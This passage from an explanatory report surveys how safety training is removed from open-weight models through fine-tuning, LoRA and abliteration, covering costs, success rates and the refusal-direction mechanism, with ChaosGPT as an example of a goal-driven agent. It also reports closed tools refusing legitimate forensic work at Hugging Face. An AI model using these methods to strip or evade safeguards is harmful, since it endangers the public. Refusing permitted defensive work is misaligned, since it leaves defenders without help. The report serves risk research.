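# Stripping safety training from open-weight models to build hostile agents

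## What is an open-weight model, and what does safety training add to it?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can download it, run it and change it. Developers usually give such a model safety training before release, which teaches it to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the parameters can cheaply undo most of that training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points to thousands of text models that people have trained further specifically to disable safeguards. Users call these models "uncensored"; this report calls them "stripped". The fear is that someone will connect a stripped model to tools, let it act by itself and tell it to do harm, at the extreme to destroy humanity. How serious that danger is depends a good deal on what harm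 the model is capable of once it no longer refuses.

### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. The network consists of simple units in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. "Parameters" means nearly the same thing as "weights". The weights contain what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy of them and a fairly short program to do the arithmetic has a copy of the model.

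One example of an open-weight model is gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it has 116.8 billion parameters in a file of 60.8 GiB (about 65 gigabytes) and runs on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

Almost all the expense of making such a model comes in pre-training. The developer feeds the network text, trillions of tokens in this case, and whenever the network predicts the next token badly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. The pre-training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 240 years on a single chip. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result of pre-training is a base model,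 which contains a great deal of knowledge and continues whatever text it receives. Given a question, it may answer, or it may produce more questions in the same style.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good responses. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own responses and the training process rewards the better ones. People may judge the responses, or a program may check the answer if the task is mathematics or code. OpenAI used post-training to teach gpt-oss-120b to reason at length before answering, browse the web and run code.

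Safety training uses the same methods, with examples and rewards that favor refusing requests such as help with a weapon. OpenAI's version, "deliberative alignment", trains a model to reason about the company's written safety rules before it replies. It was designed to make the model refuse a wide range of illicit requests and withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts written to stop a model from refusing.

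Safety training adds a tendency to refuse certain requests, which is stored in the same billions of weights as everything else the model has learned, not in a separate lock. Teaching a model to decline a question doesn't delete the answer from those weights. A developer who wants the model not to know something does better to filter the training data. OpenAI did this for gpt-oss, removing harmful text from the pre-training data with particular attention to hazardous biology. Once other people can retrain the model, they can remove a refusal with a little further training, but they have to supply any facts that the model never learned.

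### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a comparatively small set of examples. People commonly fine-tune models to draft legal documents, take medical notes, or work in a language the original developer neglected.

In its full form, fine-tuning adjusts every weight, and that takes a lot of memory, because the training program has to keep several extra numbers for each weight it is adjusting. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from the fact that a model keeps its weights in large matrices, or tables of numbers. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning replaces it with W + ΔW, where the change ΔW has as many entries as W itself. LoRA requires the change to be a product of two thin matrices:

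ΔW = BA, where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and r is much smaller than d or k.

Training leaves W unchanged and adjusts only A and B. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix with r equal to 1, this means training 2,000 numbers instead of a million. On GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, the method cut the trainable parameters to as little as 0.01% of the total and the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. The file that holds the result shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A user can also add BA to W permanently, which produces an ordinary model with the same size and speed as the original.

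LoRA was based on the hypothesis that adapting a model to a new task needs only a simple change to its weights, one with a low "intrinsic rank". Later work has mostly supported this, within limits. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of post-training, but fell behind when the dataset held more information than LoRA's thin matrices could store. This suggests that LoRA is well suited to changing how a model behaves, which includes removing refusals, but poorly suited to teaching it a large body of new knowledge.

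### Open and closed models

A closed model stays on computers that its developer controls. Customers use it through a website, an app or an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model. Every request and response passes through the developer's computers, so the developer can block dangerous questions or answers with filters, watch for patterns of abuse, check who its customers are and ban some of them.

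The developer of a closed model can also withdraw a release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and outside testers found the new version excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, as Casper and colleagues recount. Governments can withdraw closed models too. In June 2026 the US government abruptly withdrew Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

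None of these controls works once the weights are published. Filters are separate programs, and someone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. The developer sees no requests and has no accounts to ban. It can publish a corrected version, but it can't make anyone install it or take back the copies people already have. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote, and no one could have reversed that release as OpenAI reversed the GPT-4o update. Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which Bengio and colleagues consider a real obstacle for casual users, but this doesn't remove copies on private disks.

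After an open-weight model is released, the only safeguards that remain are those the developer built into the weights. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls safety training the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. That is slightly too strong, since the same document counts filtering training data among the most durable defenses available. Still, the framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organization, and Z.AI, a Chinese company, and it is striking that a company that publishes open-weight models itself would describe the problem so bluntly.

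The distinction between open-weight and closed models isn't sharp. People jailbreak closed models too, and some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models as a service, which customers have used to override safeguards. Openness also varies. Most open-weight models aren't "open source" as programmers use the term, because the developer keeps the training data and training code private, but the weights alone are enough to strip out the safety training.

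### Why developers publish weights at all

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a list of five properties that set downloadable models apart: broader access, easier customization, local use, the developer's inability to rescind access, and the developer's inability to monitor use. The safety problem is the developer's loss of control, which is also much of what attracts users.

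A hospital can protect patients' privacy by running an open-weight model on its own machines, since no records go to another company. It can also keep using the model if its internet connection fails. Some research on how models work internally requires the weights, which an API doesn't expose. Casper and colleagues, who have serious concerns about open-weight models, credit the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the frontier.

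Kimi K3, the largest open-weight release as of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. The Beijing company Moonshot AI put its weights online on 27 July for anyone to download, fine-tune and deploy (Chang, 2026, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, put the price of Moonshot's own service at a third of the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for comparable coding performance (2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*). Moonshot had business reasons for the release. It had stopped taking new subscribers three days after the launch because it ran short of computing capacity, and Krywko (2026) argues in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights could spread the model well beyond the company's own machines.

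Users of open weights also depend less on any one supplier, which sometimes matters for safety. When Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, investigated a break-in by an AI agent, some closed tools refused to help with the forensic work because of their safety restrictions. Its staff instead ran Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 locally, went through more than 17,000 of the agent's operations and contained the intrusion. This account, reported in 字母榜's *中国开源模型三连击，梁文锋开最后一枪？* (2026), comes from an industry alliance that campaigns for open models and that Hugging Face helped found, so the source is not neutral, but the case is still a fair example of refusals hindering a defender.

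No single verdict applies to all open models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that some might enable acute misuse if open, others might concentrate a great deal of power if closed, and a few might be dangerous either way. Size also makes a practical difference. Kimi K3 has about 24 times as many parameters as gpt-oss-120b and won't run on one chip, and Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the very largest models to come mainly from people with substantial computing power and expertise.

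### From model to agent

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, someone writes a program around it, usually called a "scaffold" or "harness", that lets it act. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) quotes a common definition, that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

The scaffold gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model outputs text specifying a tool and how to use it. The scaffold carries out the action, adds the result to the running record and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the job is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit. More elaborate scaffolds also keep a list of tasks, compress the record when it grows too long, or assign parts of the work to other copies of the model.

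Scaffold quality matters nearly as much as the choice of model, at least in programming. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined public results on a standard test of repairing faults in real software. The best and worst scaffolds were 19.4 percentage points apart when used with the same model, and the best and worst of Anthropic's Claude models were 22.8 points apart when used in the same scaffold. The paper also tested ten open-weight models in a minimal and an elaborate scaffold. The elaborate scaffold mainly helped the weaker models when the task was to repair a single fault, but only the stronger models could use it reliably on larger, more open-ended tasks, such as writing a whole program.

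Any plan to harm people on a large scale would be an open-ended job in this sense. The evidence is about software, so it calls for caution, but it suggests that a clever scaffold won't make a hostile agent effective if it runs on a weak model.

### What a hostile agent needs

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions under which an AI system could escape human control: it has the capability, it has a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. They mostly have in mind systems that go wrong unintentionally, though they note that a person could also direct one to do harm. For that deliberate case it helps to divide the conditions up a little differently. A hostile agent needs:

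1. a model that complies, and keeps complying through every step of the work;
2. a destructive goal;
3. a scaffold with tools, so that the model's text turns into actions;
4. enough capability and resources to succeed, which includes money, computers and access as well as skill.

Stripping supplies compliance and nothing else on this list. A stripped model has no purpose of its own that safety training was keeping down, or at least nothing in the procedure puts one there. The operator has to provide the goal, and can do it in a sentence. Scaffolds take more work to write, but programmers use them every day and plenty are free. (OpenAI published basic ones along with gpt-oss.)

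An operator can also try to train more capability into a model, but this is a separate task from removing refusals, and a harder one. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used the full resources of its own training system to fine-tune internal copies for biological and chemical harm and for hacking. Its safety advisers concluded that the copies still fell short of the level the company classes as "High" risk in either field. That was one mid-sized model in 2025, and the best open-weight models have become much stronger since, so the result is weak evidence of what a stripped copy of a current one could do.

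In practice, a system can also meet some of the four requirements without meeting the others. In 2023 an anonymous project called ChaosGPT ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop with instructions to destroy humanity. According to *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), ChaosGPT had got past the model's safety filters and had both the goal and the tools, but it could not make long-term plans, break into computers, or survive and spread.

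## How cheaply has refusal been removed from released models?

A model that complies is the easiest to get of the four things a hostile agent needs. Since 2023, researchers have removed most of the refusals from a series of released models, usually for less than $200 and sometimes for less than a dollar. They did this to warn developers, and several teams kept their stripped models and training data private. The costs they report are fairly reliable. The success rates need more care, because most of them measure how often a model refused rather than whether its answers would have helped a criminal.

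### The first demonstrations

In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight safety-trained open-weight models on a small set of harmful questions and answers, so that the models stopped refusing but kept their ordinary abilities. The paper's title is their term for this method. The models came from five organizations and had roughly 7 or 13 billion parameters. Fine-tuning each one took 100 examples and at most an hour on one GPU.

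They then asked each model 200 new questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, subjects they had kept out of the training examples. The models gave forbidden answers to between 0% and 25.5% of the questions before the fine-tuning, and to between 98% and 99.5% afterwards. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat went from 0% to 99.5%, although Meta had used about 100,000 examples to make it safe.

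All the training examples were in English, but the stripped Llama model also gave forbidden answers to 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. So the fine-tuning must have changed something general in the model, rather than teaching it each harmful answer separately.

Llama 2-Chat soon became the standard target. In *BadLlama*, Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) undid the safety training of the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the original model refused 99.03% and the stripped model refused 2.11%. With three attempts per instruction, the stripped model complied at least once with every instruction.

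They also compared this with Meta's cost to pre-train the 13-billion-parameter model, which was about $553,000 at $1.50 per chip-hour. Removing the model's safety training cost less than 0.04% as much. Spending more on pre-training doesn't protect a model from this, since anyone who downloads the weights gets the results of that pre-training for free.

In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, three of the same researchers, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter version, the most capable open-weight model when it was released. They used low-rank adaptation on a single chip, with a budget of under $200 for both the rental and the training examples. On their own set of 783 harmful questions, refusals fell from 744 to 5, or from 95% to 0.6%. On AdvBench, the stripped model refused 5 of 520 instructions, just under 1%. Its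 score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, barely changed, from 62% to 63%.

They also tried a simple jailbreak on the original Llama 2-Chat models, which still refused 35% to 55% of the time. Those remaining refusals are much of the reason to change the weights instead. Fine-tuning removes most of the safety training once, whereas a prompt has to get past it on every request.

The training examples don't have to be numerous, or even harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the smallest Llama 2-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune through its service. They put 330 harmful requests to each model and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised the share of answers graded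 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2-Chat, the share rose from 0.3% to 50% with ten examples and to 80% with a hundred.

They then fine-tuned both models on popular collections of harmless instructions, as an ordinary business might. Llama 2-Chat's rate of answers given the highest harmfulness grade rose from under 1% to between 12% and 19%, depending on the collection. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from about 5% to 24% with one collection and 32% with another. These increases are much smaller than those from deliberate stripping, but the users in this scenario had no bad intentions and no particular reason to check whether their models had become less safe.

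### From hours to minutes

By mid-2024, the price of removing refusal had fallen to a few dollars. In *Badllama 3*, Volkov (2024) used standard fine-tuning to strip safety training from the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 in five minutes on one rented chip, for less than $0.50. The 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and cost less than $2.50. Newer methods cut the times to one minute for the smaller model and 30 minutes for the larger. One method Volkov examined, now popularly called abliteration, involves no training. It edits the weights to remove a direction in the model's internal activity that largely determines whether the model refuses.

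This test used HarmBench, a newer and more varied set of harmful requests than AdvBench. The original 70-billion-parameter model attempted 7% of the requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and the fine-tuned copy attempted 96%. For cybercrime, the figures were 39% and 100%.

Such a run can produce a file of less than 100 megabytes that anyone can add to their own copy of the model, so only one person has to do the work. Twenty days after Meta released Llama 3 70B, somebody published a good stripped version.

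Volkov describes a steep fall in the compute needed to remove refusal, from hundreds of chip-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024, and credits better algorithms, which are probably only part of the explanation. The comparison holds the model's ability roughly constant, not its size. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored about as well on MMLU as the first Llama did with 65 billion, so some of the reduction comes from having fewer weights to train. The 2022 figure is also an estimate, scaled up from someone else's work on a smaller model.

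Volkov's prices cover renting the chip but not producing the training examples, which came from two earlier Badllama projects. The $2.50 figure therefore applies to a team that already has the examples and has done this before. The $200 that Lermen and colleagues spent is a better guide to the cost of a first attempt, though it doesn't include anyone's time either.

### Newer models, open and closed

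DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025, was among the first strong open-weight models to reason at length before answering. Within weeks, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organization, tested whether such reasoning makes a model's safety training harder to remove (*Illusory Safety*, 2025). They fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, rather than the full 671-billion-parameter R1. They also fine-tuned three closed models through their developers' services: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku.

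StrongREJECT, the measure used, scores a refusal as zero and an answer higher the more specific and convincing it is. Before fine-tuning, all four models refused almost everything, and the highest score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. Neither the R1 imitation's reasoning nor the closed-model companies' rules on training data gave any visible protection.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), the team's full paper, followed in July. It put the average cost of fine-tuning a closed model at about $50, and each job took 1.5 to 4 hours. Jobs on open-weight models with 8 billion parameters took about 15 minutes. In several cases, newer closed models were more vulnerable than older ones.

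These tests are a little misleading because they make closed models look nearly as weak as open-weight ones. The February report says a simple filter on the models' responses would have stopped the attacks it describes. OpenAI or Google can add such a filter at any time, but the developer of an open-weight model can't add one to copies people have already downloaded.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) extended the work of Qi and colleagues in *LLMs Can Unlearn Refusal with Only 1,000 Benign Samples*. They took 1,000 harmless questions and answers, altered them slightly, and fine-tuned 13 open-weight models on them, the largest with about 70 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned three closed models on a larger harmless set. Another program then classified each response to a harmful request as safe or unsafe.

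The share of safe responses on AdvBench fell from 94% to 34% for Llama 3.1 8B, from nearly 100% to 43% for gpt-oss-20b (the smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models), and from nearly 100% to 54% for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on the same harmless material without the alterations left it at 88%, so the alterations caused most of the drop. A company that screens training data for harmful content would have found little to flag.

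These results are weaker than those from 2023. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B still gave safe responses to two-thirds of the AdvBench requests. Low-rank adaptation was also insufficient for some models, so the team had to adjust every weight, mostly on a machine with four Nvidia H200 chips. Removing refusals therefore sometimes takes more than a small, simple change. This may not help defenders much, though, because the difficulty arose with harmless examples, and someone who has downloaded the weights can use harmful ones. Lermen and Volkov found that low-rank adaptation was sufficient with harmful examples on models just as large.

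### The largest open-weight models

Nearly all of this work concerns models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. There is less published evidence on the strongest open-weight models of 2026, which are more than ten times that size.

The clearest result concerns Moonshot's trillion-parameter Kimi K2. In *Not All Refusals Are Equal*, Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin (2026) applied abliteration to 24 open-weight models and used Kimi K2 to show that the standard method can target refusals in a single field, cybersecurity. They objected that safety training hinders people who test systems with the owner's permission. Their experiment shows that a model's size, even at this scale, does not in itself prevent the removal of refusals.

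For its successor, Kimi K2.5, there is only a second-hand figure. Nexairi Mentis' *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?*, an explainer on a small website, describes an April 2026 evaluation in which researchers fine-tuned the model for less than $500 in computing. They had also tested K2.5 as Moonshot released it. It was about as capable as GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 in fields with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it refused far fewer requests related to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, so there was less safety training to remove.

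Kimi K3 is larger still. There seems to be no easily found published test comparing K3, Z.AI's GLM-5 or DeepSeek's V4 before and after stripping. The trade publication Forkast reports that users can strip K3 with minimal fine-tuning, but bases this on earlier research with other models. That is a reasonable guess, since the method has worked on nearly every model tried so far. Hardware is a bigger obstacle than it used to be. Forkast puts the K3 download at about 1.56 terabytes, so just holding the weights in memory would take about twenty 80-gigabyte chips, while a single such chip can run gpt-oss-120b.

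Not every recent attempt has succeeded. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares new models from four families with their predecessors and finds that abliteration has not become uniformly harder. One kind of edit failed on Google's Gemma 4 31B. Among 100 versions of the edit, the 28 that disturbed the model's output least all left it refusing at least 98 of 100 harmful requests. Refusals dropped only in versions that disturbed the output far more than the researchers were prepared to accept. This was one method on one model, and fine-tuning might well have worked where the edit did not, but the result is a reason not to assume that every technique will work on every release.

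Where abliteration does work, it seems to remove most of a model's guardrails. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), a pilot study of how models respond to terrorist misuse, reports that the abliterated models had almost no guardrails.

The following table sets cost against result for the main demonstrations. The last column mixes several measures, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

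| Study | Model | Reported cost | Before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | 1 chip-hour | Forbidden answers: 0% to 99.5% |
| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Under $200 | Refusals: 99% to 2% |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Under $200 | Refusals: 95% to 0.6% |
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo (closed) | Under $0.20 | Top-graded harmful answers: 1.8% to 88.8% |
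| Volkov | Llama 3 70B | Under $2.50 | Attempts at chemical and biological requests: 7% to 96% |
| *Illusory Safety* | 70B imitation of DeepSeek R1 | No figure | Harmfulness score: at most 6% to over 80% |
| Guo and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | No figure | Safe responses: nearly 100% to 43% |

### What the tests counted

The simplest way to measure refusal is to have a program search the responses for stock phrases such as "I cannot". Gade and colleagues did this on AdvBench, which they considered too repetitive to deserve more effort (24 of its 520 instructions were variations on how to build a bomb). Lermen and colleagues mostly did the same, though a person also read all the stripped model's responses to the questions the team had written itself.

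Counting refusal phrases can overstate or understate how much refusal has been removed. As Volkov acknowledges, a model that produces gibberish gets a perfect score because it hasn't refused. The models that Guo and colleagues stripped tended to open with a few words of refusal and then answer anyway, and a phrase counter would record those answers as refusals.

Some teams did assess the quality of the answers. Yang and colleagues had two people rate the responses of their stripped Llama model, who judged 76% extremely harmful and another 18% very harmful. Gade and colleagues had an evaluator rate usefulness, and the average fell between "moderately helpful" and "very helpful". These ratings are decent evidence that the models weren't producing nonsense, but much weaker evidence that the answers were correct, because instructions can look detailed and alarming to a rater and still fail when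 someone follows them.

For most kinds of request, HarmBench, the test behind Volkov's results, counts an attempt as a success, so malware that doesn't even compile still counts. Only copyright requests require a correct result, which means reproducing the protected text accurately, and stripping brought no improvement on those. The fine-tuned copy of Llama 3 70B scored 32% against 33% for the original, and the smaller model fell from 27% to 17%. The comparison proves little about weapons or hacking, because reciting a text from memory is an unusual skill and the original model wasn't refusing these requests very consistently.

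Automated judges that grade quality are better than phrase counters, but they can also be wrong. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy and colleagues produced one version of the R1 imitation that refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness, higher than the version they chose to report. When they read its output, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that its answers had become much worse, which made it less useful to a criminal than the reported version.

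Most teams also ran general tests to show that the model had kept its abilities, and the scores usually hardly changed. These tests rely heavily on multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer with a single letter. Performance seems to drop more on longer tasks. Volkov's fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model fell from 76% to 68% on school mathematics problems, while its MMLU score stayed almost level. Guo and colleagues saw larger losses in mathematical reasoning than on simpler tasks, and gpt-oss became substantially worse at writing database queries. An agent's work is closer to these tasks than to a multiple-choice exam because it has to get many steps right in a row. However, almost all the harmful requests in these studies were single questions.

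## Why does a model keep its abilities when it loses its refusals?

Refusing is a very small part of what a model has learned, and researchers can show this without changing the weights. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested two models with 8 billion parameters on WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and computer attacks. They asked the questions first with the four options and then without them, so that the model had to answer in its own words. One of the models, Llama 3.1, refused a substantial share of the open questions but almost never refused when it was given the options. It also chose the right letter about as often on the questions it usually refused as on those it never refused, so the facts had survived safety training.

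There are two main accounts of why a model keeps its abilities when it loses its refusals. One is about where refusal sits inside the network, and the other is about which part of an answer safety training changes.

### The refusal direction

As a model processes a request, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same between requests. Each list corresponds to an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers believe that models represent concepts, such as a text's language or mood, as directions in this space.

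Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that controls refusal in 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's activations over a set of harmful requests and subtracted the average over a set of harmless ones. This cancels whatever the two sets have in common and leaves a direction that points from "harmless" towards "harmful".

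Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the average is (3, 4) for harmful requests and (3, 0) for harmless ones. The difference is (0, 4), so the refusal direction runs along the second axis. To remove it from an activation x, subtract the part of x that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r)r, where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1.

If r is (0, 1) and x is (3, 4), then x · r is 4, and subtracting 4 times (0, 1) from x leaves (3, 0). This operation is called a projection. It removes the second component, so the activation now looks like one for a harmless request. The first component, which might represent the subject of the request, is unchanged. In a real model, r is spread across thousands of axes, but the projection still removes only one dimension.

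When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction, the models stopped refusing most of a set of 100 harmful instructions. When they added the direction while the models read harmless requests, the models refused those. Google's Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga, with the explanation that yoga could be dangerous. The second experiment is strong evidence that the direction causes refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Abliteration has the same effect as projecting the direction out of the activations, but it is permanent because it changes the weights so that the network can no longer produce any activation along that direction.

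The edited models did about as well as the originals on most tests. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on the MMLU exam, down from 79.9%, and 90.8% on school mathematics, down from 91.2%. The only consistent drop was on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. The largest model of each family lost 1.0 to 3.5 points there. The test's questions cover conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to the subjects that models refuse to discuss, so the drop may be part of the loss of refusals.

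Arditi and colleagues call the direction they found a refusal direction because of what it does, but accept that it might represent "harm" or "danger". The edit left some resistance in Meta's models. With Meta's standard safety instructions at the start of each conversation, the edited Llama 2 70B complied with 4.4% of harmful requests on one test, compared with 62.9% without them. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can delete those instructions.

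### The first few words of an answer

The group that had shown how harmless fine-tuning weakens safety training later studied why so little fine-tuning is enough. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared safety-trained models with their base models, one token at a time. The two versions gave very different probabilities to the first few tokens of a response to a harmful request, but much more similar probabilities to later tokens. The paper calls this "shallow safety alignment".

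Llama 2-Chat 7B began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96.1% of 330 harmful requests. Its base version gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them, but when its answers were made to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", that share fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, the same change reduced the share from 85.4% to 1.0%. Base models are trained on enough ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can make a model look safe by doing little more than making those opening words likely.

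Conversely, when safety-trained models were given the opening of a harmful answer, they tended to continue it. Their rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to over 50% as the opening grew longer.

Ordinary training methods are likely to change mainly the start of a model's answer, because they give it little training on what to do once a harmful answer is underway. People writing example answers don't begin to explain a crime and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, once the model opens nearly all its responses with an apology, it hardly ever produces a harmful continuation for the training to penalize.

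This also explains why fine-tuning attacks work so quickly. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat 7B on 100 harmful examples, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The opening tokens changed most, and the model could already write the rest of the answer.

The depth of safety training depends on how developers train the model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that training in stages suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method between the 20th and 100th tokens. But the standard method still showed the shallow pattern two years after Qi and colleagues described it.

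### Recognizing harm without refusing

Most of the evidence suggests that a stripped model still represents harmful requests as harmful. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarizes 2025 work by Zhao and others that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the model's activations still marked the request as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that this internal signal becomes clearer as the model gets further into a harmful answer, where shallow safety training has little effect.

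In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) traced when moral understanding and refusal develop, using copies of the OLMo-3 model that the research institute Ai2 publishes from many points in training. Reblitz-Richardson compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. By the end of pre-training, the directions that represent moral content had a cosine of 0.999 with their final form. The base model had only a weak forerunner of the refusal direction, with a cosine of 0.155 to the one that later controlled refusal. Moral understanding therefore came from pre-training, and post-training built refusal almost from scratch.

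Removing the refusal direction from OLMo-3 cut its refusal rate on the test set from 25% to zero but changed its moral judgment score by only 0.02. The decision to refuse was also found in a narrow channel, at the last token the model reads before it answers. This fits both main accounts, since a decision made there would show up in the first words of the answer.

The detailed experiments used a single model with 7 billion parameters, and three other models did not all behave alike. The smaller gpt-oss model reasons before it answers, and that reasoning could lead it either to refuse or to comply. An explanation based on the first few words fits such models less well, because they write many words before the answer.

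### Where one direction isn't enough

Later research has kept the basic finding of Arditi and colleagues but complicated it. *Minionese* also describes work by Wollschläger and others that found cone-shaped families of directions, any of which could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of non-compliance, including refusing to help with crime, saying a request is incomplete and declining something the model has no means to do. The directions for these were clearly different, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6.

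Yet adding any of the 11 directions to a model's activations had much the same effect. The model refused more requests of every kind, including harmless ones, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models refused almost no harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

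*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusing out of caution and declining for lack of knowledge share a dominant direction, and that directions found from safety refusals transfer to knowledge refusals more readily than the reverse. Stripping therefore probably makes some models invent more answers when they lack the knowledge. A model that could no longer decline such questions would be a worse tool for criminals, as for anyone else, but the partial survival that Joad and colleagues measured suggests that stripped models still decline some of them.

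Refusal also varies by subject. Hadetskyi and colleagues abliterated the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 to remove only its cybersecurity refusals, which fell from 100% to 7% on their own test. The model still refused all requests for explicit content and 75% of those about violence, though only 44% of those about invading privacy. On requests from public tests, cybercrime refusals fell only from 88% to 51%. The researchers work for a security company that wants such models, so they had a reason to look for a selective method, but they report both results.

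Hadetskyi and colleagues tested 24 models and found that refusal is often spread over many layers, especially in the largest models, and that a model's size does not reliably predict how easily refusal can be removed. Under one fixed procedure, refusals fell by 38.9 percentage points in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and by 1.4 points in Qwen3-14B, and did not change in Mistral Large, which has 123 billion parameters. The researchers consider the type of safety training one of the best predictors, but this is hard to reconcile with the Qwen results, since they list the same type for both models. Resisting this procedure does not make a model safe, because they acknowledge that other tools can still remove its refusals, though less selectively.

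The edited models complied less reliably the more a request differed from the requests used to make the edit. A high compliance rate on a test with similar requests may therefore overstate how often a stripped model will comply on unfamiliar tasks.

Refusal may involve several directions in many layers, but it still overlaps very little with whatever a model uses to answer exam questions. Across all 24 models, the largest fall in MMLU score was 2.8 points, in DeepSeek-V3, and no other model's score changed by more than 0.6.

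### The safety gap

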